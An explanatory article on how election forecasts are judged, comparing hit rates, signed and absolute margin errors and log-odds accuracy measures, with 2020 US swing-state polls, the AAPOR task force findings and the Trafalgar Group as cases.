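# Calling the winner and getting the margin right: how election forecasts are judged, with the 2020 US swing-state polls as the case

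## What the polls said and what happened in the 2020 swing states

An election forecast estimates who will win an election, by how much, or with what probability. After the count, journalists, campaigns and scholars judge the forecast by comparing it with the result. They do not all compare the same thing, and a forecast that named the wrong winner can be closer to the final margin than one that named the right winner.

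In the US presidential election of 3 November 2020, Joe Biden, the Democrat, beat the sitting Republican president, Donald Trump. In most of the close states, the polls had the right candidate ahead but overstated his lead. The Trafalgar Group, a polling firm that tended to show Trump stronger than other firms did, had him ahead in several states that he lost.

### How the election works

Americans elect their president state by state. Each state has as many electors as it has seats in Congress, the District of Columbia has three, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win. In almost every state, the candidate with the most votes takes all the electors, however small the lead. Maine and Nebraska instead give two electors to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district. A candidate can therefore win the most votes nationally and still lose, as Hillary Clinton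 did in 2016. She won 48.2% of the national vote to Trump's 46.1%, according to The Millennial Source's *How accurate were the state polls in the 2020 election?* (2020), but lost by 227 electors to 304.

In 2020 Biden won by 306 electors to 232, with 81.3 million votes to Trump's 74.2 million, according to GameTimePA's *2020 Presidential Election Results & Electoral Map* (2020). But his leads in Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin, which had 37 electors between them, totaled just under 43,000 votes. Had Trump won those three states, each candidate would have had 269 electors, and the House of Representatives would have chosen the president.

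Forecasters put most of their effort into the swing states, the ones that either party could win. The eight considered here are Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. In 2016, Trump won all of them except Nevada, but his margins in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin were each less than one percentage point.

### Polls, polling averages and forecast models

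A pollster asks a few hundred or a few thousand people how they will vote, then weights the answers, counting some people more than others, so that the sample resembles the expected electorate in age, race, education and other traits. The result is a share for each candidate. A poll measures only what people say they will do at the time they are interviewed, and some of them have not decided.

Marquette Law School's last Wisconsin poll, from late October 2020, had Biden on 48% and Trump on 43%. A poll's *margin* is the leading candidate's share minus the runner-up's, in percentage points, so this poll's margin was Biden +5. Its *call*, the winner it implies, was Biden. In the certified count, Biden had 49.4% and Trump 48.8%, a margin of Biden +0.6. The poll's call was right, but its margin was more than four points too high.

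Polls of the same race sometimes differ widely. In the same week that Marquette's Wisconsin poll had Biden ahead by 5, an ABC News/Washington Post poll had him ahead by 17 and Trafalgar's had a tie. A *polling average* combines many polls of one race into a single estimated margin. Whoever runs it must decide which polls to include, how far back to go and how much weight to give each poll, and those choices affect the result. For Michigan, the final average was Biden +7.9 at FiveThirtyEight, the site founded by the statistician Nate Silver, and Biden +4.2 at RealClearPolitics, a rival site.

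A *forecast model* takes the polls, often adds other data such as past election results, allows for possible polling errors, and produces an expected margin and a probability of winning. It also has to account for undecided voters. FiveThirtyEight's final average in Florida had Biden on 49.1% and Trump on 46.6%, with more than 4% of the vote assigned to neither. The Millennial Source reports that its model projected 50.9% and 48.4%, which leaves less than 1% unassigned. Biden's lead is 2.5 points in both. In Georgia, he led by 1.2 points in the average and 0.9 in the projection. The gaps are small on the eve of an election, but an average and a projection are different quantities, and mixing them in one column would make the comparison less clear.

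### The eight states

The table sets FiveThirtyEight's final polling averages beside the certified results, with the largest miss first.

| State | Electors | Final polling average | Certified margin | Right call? | Average too favourable to Biden by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 10 | Biden +8.4 | Biden +0.6 | Yes | 7.8 |
| Florida | 29 | Biden +2.5 | Trump +3.4 | No | 5.9 |
| Michigan | 16 | Biden +7.9 | Biden +2.8 | Yes | 5.1 |
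| Pennsylvania | 20 | Biden +4.6 | Biden +1.2 | Yes | 3.4 |
| North Carolina | 15 | Biden +1.8 | Trump +1.3 | No | 3.1 |
| Nevada | 6 | Biden +5.3 | Biden +2.4 | Yes | 2.9 |
| Arizona | 11 | Biden +2.6 | Biden +0.3 | Yes | 2.3 |
| Georgia | 16 | Biden +1.2 | Biden +0.2 | Yes | 1.0 |

The averages for Nevada, North Carolina and Pennsylvania are based on candidates' shares that ecdab (2020) copied from FiveThirtyEight into *Polling versus Election Results*, a post on the forum Democratic Underground. Subtracting rounded shares can make a margin off by a tenth of a point, which doesn't affect anything below.

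The averages had the right candidate ahead in six states and the wrong one in Florida and North Carolina. Wang (2020), in *Presidential Polling Error*, identified the same two misses three days after the election, when several counts were unfinished. Lambert (2020), in *The 2020 election's polling errors are eerily similar to four years ago*, found that FiveThirtyEight's model also missed only those two of 14 battleground states.

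The right-hand column shows that all eight averages were too favourable to Biden, Wisconsin's by far the most. Wisconsin still counts as a correct call, but only because Biden's lead in the average there was 0.6 points larger than the 7.8-point miss. North Carolina counts as a wrong call even though its miss was less than half as large. A miss of 7.8 points would also have produced a wrong call in Arizona, Georgia, Nevada and Pennsylvania.

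The evidence that uncommitted voters went to Trump in 2020 is weaker than it looks. ecdab concluded that they did because Biden's share in the polling averages was close to his share of the vote in most states, while Trump's was too low. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022), in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, examined the year's public polls for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body. They found that Trump's share was too low by 3.3 points on average and Biden's too high by only 1.0. But when they left undecided voters out of the calculation, Biden's share had the larger error, at 3.1 points too high, while Trump's was 1.4 points too low. They also cite exit polls in which people who decided in the last week were as likely to choose Biden as Trump.

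The error in the margin, by contrast, hardly depends on whether undecided voters are included. It is 4.3 points with them and 4.5 without them. This is a good practical reason to judge polls by the margin instead of by one candidate's share.

### Sampling error, and what it leaves out

Some error is unavoidable. A pollster who interviews 1,000 randomly chosen voters will by luck get a few too many supporters of one candidate, and a second pollster using identical methods will get a slightly different answer. This is *sampling error*. The *margin of error* that pollsters print beside their results describes its likely size. Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, explain it as "wiggle room", the range in which the true answer probably falls. (The phrase is an unlucky one here, since it has nothing to do with the margin between the candidates.)

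For a candidate with share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and a candidate near 50%, that is about 3 percentage points either way.

The margin of error on the lead is about twice as large as the margin on each candidate's share, because the two shares move against each other. Suppose that in every hundred interviews the pollster reaches one Biden voter too many and one Trump voter too few. Biden's share is then one point too high, Trump's is one point too low, and Biden's lead is two points too high. If everyone supported one of the two, Biden's lead would be 2*p* − 1, where *p* is his share, so any error in *p* would count double. A few undecided people bring the factor slightly below two. According to Pew Research Center, when the margin of error on each candidate is 3 points, a lead has to reach about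 6 points before a reader can be confident that it is more than sampling luck.

In Wisconsin, Marquette's final poll had Biden ahead by 5 points, with a printed margin of error of 4.4. The margin of error on a lead is about double the printed figure, or nearly 9 points here, so the actual result of Biden +0.6 was within the poll's range. The New York Times and Siena College poll had Biden ahead by 11, with a printed margin of error of 3.2. Doubling that gives a range from about Biden +5 to Biden +17, and the result was well below it.

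One poll could miss by more than its margin of error through bad luck, but luck is less likely to explain a large miss in the average, because averaging reduces sampling error. Thirteen Wisconsin polls finished between 30 October and 2 November, with about 11,300 likely voters in total. A single random sample of that size would have a margin of error of under 2 points on the lead, but FiveThirtyEight's average was off by 7.8 points. Twelve of the thirteen polls erred in Biden's favour, whereas chance alone would have scattered them on both sides of the result.

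Sampling luck was therefore not the only cause of the error. The formula assumes that every voter is equally likely to end up in the sample, but voters can choose not to respond. If one candidate's supporters respond less often, and weighting by age or education does not correct for this, every pollster will tend to miss in the same direction, and interviewing more people will not help. Clinton and colleagues concluded that nonresponse caused at least some of the 2020 error. They could not establish how, because that would require knowing how the people who did not respond had voted.

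2020 was not unusual in this respect. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 general-election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. If sampling were the only source of error, about 5% of the polls should have missed by more than their theoretical margin of error on the lead, but about 23% did. A margin wide enough to cover 95% of the misses would have to be around 13 points either way, compared with a theoretical figure of about 7. Courtney Kennedy, who directs survey research at Pew and co-wrote the "wiggle room" explanation, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). That seems fair if readers take the published margin for the whole uncertainty, though it is still useful as a minimum.

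### Three questions to ask of a forecast

Once the votes are in, there are three things to ask about any forecast:

1. Did it name the winner?
2. How far off was its margin?
3. How much probability did it give to what happened?

Two polling averages can miss the margin by almost the same amount even when only one of them has the right winner, as happened in Georgia. FiveThirtyEight's final average had Biden ahead by 1.2 points, and RealClearPolitics' had Trump ahead by 1.0. Biden won by 0.2, so FiveThirtyEight missed the margin by 1.0 point and RealClearPolitics by 1.2.

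A forecast can also get better at calling winners from one election to the next while getting worse on margins, as FiveThirtyEight's model did between 2016 and 2020. Lambert calculated that the model missed the margin in the 14 battleground states by an average of 3.4 points in 2016 and 4.1 points in 2020. It named the wrong winner in five of those states in 2016 and in two in 2020. Lambert suspected that the backlash against pollsters was milder in 2020 because the candidate the forecasts favoured had won.

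The question about probability applies only to forecasts that state one, not to a bare poll or polling average. It also changes what counts as a mistake. FiveThirtyEight's model rated Florida as only leaning towards Biden, a label for chances between 60% and 74%. That gave Trump, who won the state, at least a one-in-four chance.

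## Judging a forecast by whether its winner won

The simplest way to judge forecasters is to count how often the candidate they had ahead went on to win. The *hit rate* is the share of calls that turn out right:

hit rate = 100% × right calls ÷ all calls

The success rate depends a good deal on whether one counts states or individual polls. FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecast called 48 of 50 states correctly, or 96%. In the site's set of polls from 2019–20, 79% had the eventual winner ahead, the same as its historical average.

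About a week after the election, Silver granted that many of the polls' margins were far off, including those in Wisconsin and Florida. But he defended the polls because they had probably named the winner in 48 states, and "that's usually how polls are judged", he wrote, according to TheWrap's *Nate Silver Dismisses ‘The Polls-Were-Wrong Storyline’ From 2020 Election* (2020).

FiveThirtyEight's averages called 48 of 50 states correctly, but 42 of those were easy. Only five states changed sides between 2016 and 2020: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Someone who predicted that every state would vote as it had in 2016 would therefore have been right in 45. The polls did improve on that method in the eight swing states, where FiveThirtyEight's averages were right six times and the 2016 results would have been right three times.

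The count by polls comes out lower mainly because pollsters do so much of their work in close races. Few clients want to pay for a poll of Alabama or Vermont when they could have one of Georgia, as Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* (2025) points out. (Silver Bulletin is the newsletter that Silver started after leaving FiveThirtyEight.)

### Better polls, fewer right calls

The hit rate can fall even as polls get more accurate, as it did in 2022. *Polls Were Historically Accurate in 2021-22* (2023) summarizes FiveThirtyEight's analysis of that cycle, which found that 72% of polls had the right winner, the lowest share since 1998. The hit rate was 77% in 2015–16, when polls had Clinton ahead. Yet the 2021–22 polls missed the margin by only 4.8 points on average, compared with 7.7 in 1998. ABC News, which owned FiveThirtyEight, called its podcast on the subject *Polls haven't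 been this accurate since at least 1998* (2023).

The same thing happened two years later. Silver Bulletin found that the hit rate for 2023–24 was 70%, a new low, while the average error of 4.5 points was the smallest in its database. Only 63% of presidential general-election polls had the right winner. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025), the professional association's review, found that state polls were more accurate than in any presidential election since 1944.

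The hit rate was low largely because the races were close. Silver Bulletin sorted polls since 1998 by the size of the lead they showed. When the lead was under 3 points, the candidate ahead won 56% of the time, compared with almost 70% for leads of 3 to 6 points and 86% for leads of 6 to 10. Pollsters who mostly survey near-ties in a given year will therefore have a low hit rate even if they do their work well.

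Polls can also pick the winner unusually often without being unusually close on the margin. Trump led the 2024 Republican primaries by so much that nearly any poll would have shown the right winner, and primary polls had the winner ahead unusually often that year. But presidential primaries were the only type of race in which polling errors were not smaller than average.

Axios' *How most late-cycle polls actually performed* (2022) compared nearly 250 late polls from the 2022 midterms with the results. It found that the averages in Florida's races for governor and senator understated the Republicans by seven to eight points. Both Republicans won by more than 15 points, so the averages still had the right winners. In Georgia's races for the same offices, the averages were off by less than a point. But the candidates in the first round of the Senate race there finished about one point apart,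 and in a race that close even a good poll can easily have the wrong candidate ahead.

### The chance of a right call

A little probability theory shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that a candidate wins by *m* points. A poll shows that candidate's margin as *m* + *e*, where *e* is the poll's error. Suppose also that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, with standard deviation *s*, so that about two-thirds of polls land within *s* points of the true margin. The poll has the right winner whenever *m* + *e* is above zero, which is to say whenever the error against the winner is smaller than the winning margin. The chance of that is

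P(right call) = Φ(*m*/*s*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 50%, and Φ(1) is about 84%.

If *s* = 5, the average miss is about 4 points. In a race won by 0.3 points, as Arizona was in 2020, the chance of calling the winner correctly is then Φ(0.06), or about 52%. In a race won by 8.3 points, it is Φ(1.66), or about 95%. A pollster judged by whether it called the winner would therefore tend to look much better in the second race, even if it worked equally well in both.

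Greater skill barely helps in the close race. A pollster who cut *s* in half, to 2.5, would raise the chance of a right call there from 52% to 55%. Reaching 95% would require an *s* of about 0.18 points, which would take a random sample of roughly 300,000 voters and no error except sampling error. So a hit rate depends at least as much on how close the races were as on the pollsters' skill.

Silver Bulletin's percentages show the same pattern, but they are not a direct test of this formula, because they are based on the lead in the poll and the formula uses the lead in the final count.

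### Right because they were wrong

The formula so far assumes that errors scatter evenly around the result. In 2020 they did not, because the polls had a large *shared error*, the part of the miss that most polls have in common and that averaging does not remove. If the shared error is *b* points towards the eventual winner, the polls centre on *m* + *b* instead of *m*, and the chance of a right call becomes

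P(right call) = Φ((*m* + *b*)/*s*)

In a race won by 0.6 points, the margin in Wisconsin, and with *s* = 3, a poll without shared error has a 58% chance of showing the winner ahead. A shared error of 7 points towards the winner makes the polls far worse but raises that chance to Φ(2.53), which is over 99%. The same error towards the loser would lower it to about 2%.

The effect is even stronger for a polling average. Averaging makes *s* smaller, so whether the average shows the right winner depends almost entirely on whether *m* + *b* is above or below zero. An average of very many polls will show the right winner if the shared error favours that candidate by any amount, or if it favours the loser by less than the winning margin.

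The table shows the formula's results for the eight swing states, again with *s* = 3. The shared error in each state is the miss of FiveThirtyEight's final average there. The last column shows the results if every miss had been the same size but had favoured Trump.

| State | Certified margin | Chance of a right call with no shared error | With the 2020 error, towards Biden | With an equal error towards Trump |
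|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Biden +0.6 | 58% | over 99% | 1% |
| Florida | Trump +3.4 | 87% | 20% | over 99% |
| Michigan | Biden +2.8 | 82% | over 99% | 22% |
| Pennsylvania | Biden +1.2 | 66% | 94% | 23% |
| North Carolina | Trump +1.3 | 67% | 27% | 93% |
| Nevada | Biden +2.4 | 79% | 96% | 43% |
| Arizona | Biden +0.3 | 54% | 81% | 25% |
| Georgia | Biden +0.2 | 53% | 66% | 39% |
| Average | | 68% | 73% | 43% |

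On these assumptions, the shared error of 2020 raised the expected hit rate in the swing states from 68% to 73%. It made correct calls more likely in the six states that Biden won and less likely in the two that he lost. An error of the same size towards Trump would have left the averages just as far from the results, but cut the expected hit rate to 43%. The averages would have had Trump ahead in all eight states and been right in two of them instead of six.

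The value *s* = 3 is only illustrative, but Pennsylvania's polls are a real example. They overstated the Democrat by an average of 4.5 points in 2016 and 3.0 points in 2020, according to the Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *Polling in the 2022 PA Midterms*. In 2016, 7% of the polls had the right winner, and in 2020, 79% did (the match with the national figure is a coincidence). The average miss fell only from 4.7 points to 4.0, which is too small an improvement to explain the jump. The share rose because Clinton lost the state by 0.7 points, while Biden won it by 1.2.

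Pennsylvania's 2022 polls show how the winning margin affects whether polls pick the right winner. They understated the Democratic candidates for governor and senator by similar amounts, 3.7 and 4.0 points. Josh Shapiro won the governorship by almost 15 points, and every poll had him ahead. John Fetterman won the Senate seat by about 5 points, and only 47% of polls had him ahead, although the average miss was smaller in the Senate race.

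Shared error also helps explain the low hit rate in 2024. Silver Bulletin calculated that polls overstated Democrats by 4.7 points in 2020 and by 2.9 in 2024. The 2024 error was smaller but lowered the hit rate more, because the Democrat, Kamala Harris, lost all seven of that year's close states.

### Equal misses with opposite results

The hit rate can also rank the worse of two forecasts for the same race higher. Branstetter, Chian and colleagues (2024), in *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts*, give a hypothetical example from Arizona, which Biden won by 0.3 points. Forecaster A predicts Biden +20 and forecaster B predicts Trump +0.1. The hit rate favors A for naming the winner, even though A missed the margin by 19.7 points and B missed it by only 0.4. Branstetter and colleagues report a hit rate for their own model alongside other measures, but they consider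 it the crudest of them.

If forecasts are judged only by whether they picked the winner, the ABC News/Washington Post poll that had Biden ahead by 17 points in Wisconsin counts as right, while RealClearPolitics' Georgia average, which missed the margin by only 1.2 points, counts as wrong.

Two contests in the midterm elections of November 2026, when polls generally understated the Democrats, make the same point with misses of equal size. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, compared RealClearPolitics' final averages with the count on the day after the election:

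- In Georgia's Senate race, the average had the Democrat, Jon Ossoff, ahead by 8.6 points, and he was winning by 18.0. The miss was 9.4 points and the call was right.
- In the Texas governor's race, the average had the Republican, Greg Abbott, ahead by 2.3 points, and the Democrat, Gina Hinojosa, was winning by 7.1. The miss was 9.4 points and the call was wrong.

These were early counts, so the figures may have moved. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, later put the Georgia miss at almost 10 points. But the comparison does not depend on a few tenths. Texas also elected a senator that day, and the average for that race missed by 9.5 points but had the right candidate, James Talarico, ahead. The two Texas averages were wrong by practically the same amount in the same direction, but only one counts as a failure, because Talarico's winning margin of 12.1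 points was larger than the miss and Hinojosa's margin of 7.1 was smaller.

Hit rates also cannot distinguish between pollsters who all get the winners right. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, examined final polls in six 2026 Senate races that had looked like toss-ups. The New York Times/Siena and AtlasIntel had the right winner in all six, and YouGov in all five that it polled. All three had a hit rate of 100%, but YouGov's average miss was 4.0 points, nearly double the 2.1 of the Times/Siena polls.

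### The case for counting winners

There are still good reasons to care whether a forecast had the right winner. Elections decide who holds power, and the margin usually doesn't change that. Biden won Arizona by 0.3 points and got all 11 of its electors, as he would have if he had won by 20. People also want to know who will win. Keeter (2026) says in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that "Who's going to win?" is the question pollsters hear most often around election time.

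Some decisions depend only on who wins. A news organization about to declare a state for one candidate needs to have the right winner, however close its estimate of the margin. The Associated Press, which declares winners across the country, runs a large survey of voters called AP VoteCast with the research organization NORC. AP-NORC's *Assessing AP VoteCast 2024* (2025) therefore gives the survey's hit rate at 5 p.m. on Election Day, the time that matters most for editorial decisions. At that hour the survey had the right winner in 96% of races for president, senator and governor, including 47 of the 50 states in the presidential race. It also had Harris ahead by 2.0 points in the national vote, which Trump won. That is a serious miss for someone studying public opinion, but it matters much less for declaring winners because the national vote doesn't decide who becomes president.

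The other advantage of a hit rate is that it is hard to fudge. A pollster reporting an average error must decide how to treat undecided voters and which polls to include, and can choose whatever looks best. Counting correct winners leaves much less room for that. After the 2022 midterms, the Democratic-leaning firm Data for Progress posted what seemed to be an unfinished press release, with "xx" in place of some numbers, declaring itself more accurate than any other pollster. Joseph Campbell, author of *Lost in a Gallup*, a book on polling failures, noted that the firm had indicated the wrong winners in Arizona and Nevada. Its margins might still have been good, but those two calls would be wrong whichever measure it chose.

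Forecasters can still choose which races to call. The Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates how competitive each race is, puts the closest ones in a "Toss Up" category and names no favourite. Its *How Accurate Are Cook Political Report's Race Ratings?* shows that its "Lean" ratings have been right about 94% of the time and its "Likely" ratings about 97%. This is a reasonable way to rate races, but those percentages can't be compared with the hit rate of a pollster who publishes a number in every close state. The six Senate races of 2026 that Stevenson examined were all Cook toss-ups, so the Democrats' wins in all six don't count for or against Cook's "Lean" and "Likely" records. Branstetter and colleagues are stricter with their own model and count a race as a failure if they can't forecast it for lack of polls.

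Comparing forecasters only on races they all called removes this problem and the advantage of having easier races. A forecaster can still benefit from the luck of leaning towards whichever party wins. The comparison also leaves few races, and each is scored only as right or wrong. Reliably distinguishing a pollster whose calls are right 80% of the time from one whose calls are right 70% of the time would take nearly 300 polls from each, even if every poll's error were independent.

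## Judging a forecast by its margin

The error on the margin measures how far off a forecast was, which a hit rate does not. It can be calculated with or without regard to which candidate the error favored.

### Absolute and signed error

Write every margin as Biden's share minus Trump's, so that a Trump lead is a negative number. Then:

signed error = forecast margin − actual margin

absolute error = the signed error without its plus or minus sign

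A positive signed error means the forecast was too favourable to Biden, and a negative one means it was too favourable to Trump. The sign is easy to get wrong. Clinton and colleagues use the same definition in their review for AAPOR, but one of their examples has the wrong sign. In it, a poll has Trump ahead by 7 and he wins by 10, and they give the signed error as −3. Their own formula gives −7 − (−10) = +3, because the poll was too favourable to Biden.

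Arizona, which Biden won by 0.3 points, shows how the two errors differ. Ellis (2020) lists the last five public polls there:

| Poll | Margin | Signed error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News/Marist | Tie | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| CNBC/Change Research | Biden +3 | +2.7 | 2.7 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Biden +2 | +1.7 | 1.7 |
| Emerson College | Biden +2 | +1.7 | 1.7 |
| Rasmussen Reports | Trump +4 | −4.3 | 4.3 |
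| Average | Biden +0.6 | +0.3 | 2.1 |

These polls missed by 2.1 points on average, but some leaned towards Biden and others towards Trump, so the signed errors nearly cancelled. The average signed error is also the error of a simple polling average. Averaging the five polls would have put Biden ahead by 0.6 points, only 0.3 more than his actual margin.

Every Wisconsin poll that finished on 1 or 2 November was too favourable to Biden, by between 3.4 and 9.4 points. Because the errors all had the same sign, none cancelled out, and the average absolute error was the same size as the average signed error.

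The error of a simple average of polls is never larger than the average error of those polls, and it is smaller whenever some polls overstate the margin and others understate it. So a pollster can be more accurate than almost all its rivals and still be less accurate than the average of their polls. This matters a good deal in judging the Trafalgar Group.

Judging polls by their margins requires both the average signed error and the average absolute error. If a pollster overstated Biden's margin by 10 points in half the states and Trump's by 10 in the other half, its average signed error would be zero, even though every poll was far off. Its average absolute error would be 10 points, which shows the size of the misses, but absolute error can't show whether a year's polls favoured one party.

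### Mosteller's measures and the log-odds measure

People have argued about how to score polls since 1948, when the pollsters had Thomas Dewey beating President Harry Truman and Truman won. The Social Science Research Council set up a committee, which took five weeks to work out what had gone wrong. The statistician Frederick Mosteller wrote its chapter on measuring error and proposed eight measures. Martin, Traugott and Kennedy (2005), in *A Review and Proposal for a New Measure of Poll Accuracy*, describe the two that later reviewers used most:

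- **Measure 3** is the average miss on each candidate's share, ignoring signs.
- **Measure 5** is the miss on the gap between the top two candidates, which is the error on the margin.

FiveThirtyEight's final Wisconsin average had Biden on 52.1% and Trump on 43.7%. Biden got 49.4% and Trump 48.8%, so the average was 2.7 points too high for Biden and 5.1 too low for Trump. Measure 3, the average size of those two errors, is 3.9 points. Measure 5, the error in the margin, is 7.8. Measure 5 is always twice measure 3 when a poll has one candidate too high and the other too low.

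Undecided voters break this relationship, because they can make both candidates' shares too low. For example, two Wisconsin polls from late October rank differently depending on the measure. Marquette had Biden on 48% and Trump on 43%, which were 1.4 and 5.8 points too low. Emerson College had them on 52% and 45%, which was 2.6 points too high for Biden and 3.8 too low for Trump. Emerson did better by measure 3, at 3.2 to Marquette's 3.6, but Marquette did better on the margin, missing it by 4.4 points to Emerson's 6.4.

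The pollster Warren Mitofsky compared the measures in 1998 and preferred the error on the margin. It works the same way however many candidates are running, and news reports usually quote the margin. But undecided voters can distort this measure too. Martin and colleagues imagine an election that a Republican wins by 60% to 40%. A poll with the Republican on 30%, the Democrat on 20% and half the voters undecided has the ratio between the candidates exactly right, at three to two. But its margin is 10 points and the actual margin is 20, so its error on measure 5 is 10 points.

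Their solution is to compare odds instead of subtracting percentages. Let *r* and *d* be the Republican's and the Democrat's shares in the poll, and *R* and *D* their shares of the vote. Then:

*A* = ln [ (*r*/*d*) ÷ (*R*/*D*) ]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the poll has the balance between the two candidates right, the ratio is 1 and *A* is 0. A positive *A* means that the poll was too Republican, and a negative *A* that it was too Democratic, which is the opposite of the sign convention for signed error above. In the imaginary election *r*/*d* and *R*/*D* are both 1.5, so *A* is 0 however many voters are undecided.

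Take the ABC News/Washington Post poll that had Biden ahead by 17 points in Wisconsin, with 57% to Trump's 40%:

- In the poll, *r*/*d* = 40/57 = 0.70.
- In the vote, *R*/*D* = 48.8/49.4 = 0.99.
- The first divided by the second is 0.71, and *A* = ln 0.71 = −0.34.

*A* can also be used to test whether chance could explain the miss. Its standard error is 1/√(*nrd*), where *n* counts only the people who chose one of the two candidates, and *r* and *d* are the candidates' shares of that group. About 785 people in this poll chose one of the two, so the standard error is 0.073. Sampling error alone should keep *A* within about 0.14 of zero 95% of the time, and this poll's *A* of −0.34 is far outside that range. Marquette's poll had an *A* of −0.10, which is within its range of ±0.15. The test assumes a simple random sample, so it is too strict for real polls, where weighting adds some error.

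In a close race, using *A* seldom changes the ranking much, since each point of error on the margin adds about 0.02 to the size of *A*. American Research Group's *2020 US Presidential Election Pollster Ratings* (2021) scored the national polls by *A*, reversing the sign so that a positive score meant too favourable to Biden. SurveyUSA had Biden ahead by 8 points and Rasmussen by 1. He won the national vote by 4.5, so each missed by 3.5, and their scores were 0.08 and −0.07. In a lopsided race, the same error in points produces a larger *A*. A poll that shows 55–45 when the result is a tie and a poll that shows 75–25 when the result is 80–20 are both 10 points off on the margin. Ignoring signs, *A* is 0.20 for the first poll and 0.29 for the second.

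*A* is most useful for comparing different elections. Martin and colleagues averaged it over the final national polls of three presidential elections and got +0.28 for 1948, −0.08 for 1996 and +0.06 for 2000. The errors of 1996 and 2000 were about the same size but in opposite directions. In 1996 the polls had Bill Clinton ahead and he won easily, so few people remember it as a bad year for polls. In 2000, 14 of the 19 polls had George W. Bush winning the popular vote, which Al Gore won.

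Only about 4% of respondents in the late state polls of 2020 chose neither Biden nor Trump, so the simple error in percentage points is enough for the rest of the comparison.

### How far off the 2020 polls were

Clinton and colleagues examined 66 national polls and 438 state polls from the last two weeks of the campaign. The national polls missed the margin by 4.5 points on average and the state polls by 5.1. The average signed errors were almost as large, at 3.9 points towards Biden in the national polls and 4.3 in the state polls. The national error was the largest in 40 years.

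The state polls' average absolute error was 5.1 points in both 2016 and 2020, but the 2020 polls erred more consistently in one direction. Half the sum of the average absolute error and the average signed error gives the part of the error that came from polls too favourable to the Democrat. For 2020 this is (5.1 + 4.3)/2 = 4.7 points, leaving 0.4 from polls too favourable to Trump. The signed error in 2016 was 3.0, so the parts were about 4 points and 1 point. In 2008 the individual state polls missed by 3.4 points on average but favoured neither side overall, so the parts were nearly equal, at about 1.7 points each.

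FiveThirtyEight reported a larger average error for the same election cycle, 6.3 points. It counted different polls. The AAPOR figures of 4.5 and 5.1 cover only the presidential general election and only the last two weeks. FiveThirtyEight also counted polls for Congress, for governor and for the presidential primaries, and went back three weeks from each election. The choice of races probably explains most of the gap. Timing made little difference in AAPOR's data, where state presidential polls from the last three days still missed by 4.7 points. But polls for senator and governor missed by 6.7, and Clinton and colleagues give 6.2 for those and the presidential polls together. (If each poll counted equally, the combined figure would be about 5.6, so they must have combined them in some other way.)

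The errors reported for polling averages are lower still. Silver estimated soon after the election that FiveThirtyEight's averages had understated Trump by around 3.7 points in 18 competitive states and districts, according to Dorman at Fox News. Pew Research Center found that the site's averages overstated the Democrats by about 4 points in 12 battleground states. In the eight swing states considered here, the average miss was 3.9 points.

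### What AAPOR ruled out

Clinton and colleagues tested the popular explanations for the error and rejected several of them as the main cause:

- **Undecided voters who went to Trump.** Exit polls counted against this, and so does arithmetic. Even if the whole undecided 4% had voted for Trump, that would have moved the margin by only 4.0 points, and the average signed error was 4.3.
- **Failure to weight by education.** This was a leading suspect after 2016. But of the 317 late state polls that described their weighting, 92% took education into account.
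- **"Shy" Trump voters**, who supposedly hid their choice from interviewers. The error was there in online polls too, where nobody has to tell an interviewer anything. It was also larger in races for senator and governor, where Trump was not a candidate.
- **Turnout.** Official records of who voted showed that Biden's and Trump's supporters were equally likely to turn out after saying they would.
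- **The wrong mix of ages, races or education levels.** When the task force reweighted polls to match the result, these groups' shares hardly changed.

That reweighting required more Republicans, or more people who had voted for Trump in 2016. This points towards nonresponse, which could have caused the error in at least two ways. Too few Republicans may have answered, or the right number may have answered but been less loyal to Trump than the Republicans who didn't answer. The polls would look the same either way. New voters could also have caused some of the error, since nobody knows whether the new voters who answered were typical.

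The differences between states do not establish the cause of the error either. Polls overstated Biden by 5.3 points on average in states that Trump had won by more than 5 points in 2016, and by about 3.5 in states that Hillary Clinton had won by that much. This would fit with Trump's supporters avoiding pollsters. But Clinton and colleagues point out that Biden's supporters in Republican states may have been unusually keen to answer, which would produce the same pattern.

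### The Trafalgar Group

In AAPOR's results, polls that combined telephone and online interviews had the smallest average signed error of any type, 2.4 points. But they had the right winner least often, 56% of the time, compared with 82% for polls conducted only online. Almost half of the telephone-and-online polls came from a single pollster, which Clinton and colleagues do not name. These polls were more likely than others to have Trump ahead, and more of them were in states that had been close in 2016.

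The Trafalgar Group is the best-known case of the same pattern. Robert Cahaly founded the firm, which began publishing polls in 2016. That year it was the only pollster to show Trump ahead in Michigan and nearly the only one to show him ahead in Pennsylvania. Trump won both states. Cahaly believed that some Trump supporters gave pollsters the answer they thought was socially acceptable. To get around this, Trafalgar kept its questionnaires short and asked people how they thought their neighbours would vote. It reached people by live and automated calls, texts, online panels and two methods that it kept secret.

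Other pollsters criticized Trafalgar for publishing so little about how it turned these answers into results. Cahaly said in November 2020 that he wasn't interested in explaining. "Just judge us by whether we get it right," he said.

Robert Cahaly of the Trafalgar Group had predicted that Trump would win the election. Trafalgar's final polls had Trump ahead in seven of the eight swing states and tied with Biden in Wisconsin. Of those seven, Trump won only Florida and North Carolina, so Trafalgar picked the wrong winner in Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada and Pennsylvania.

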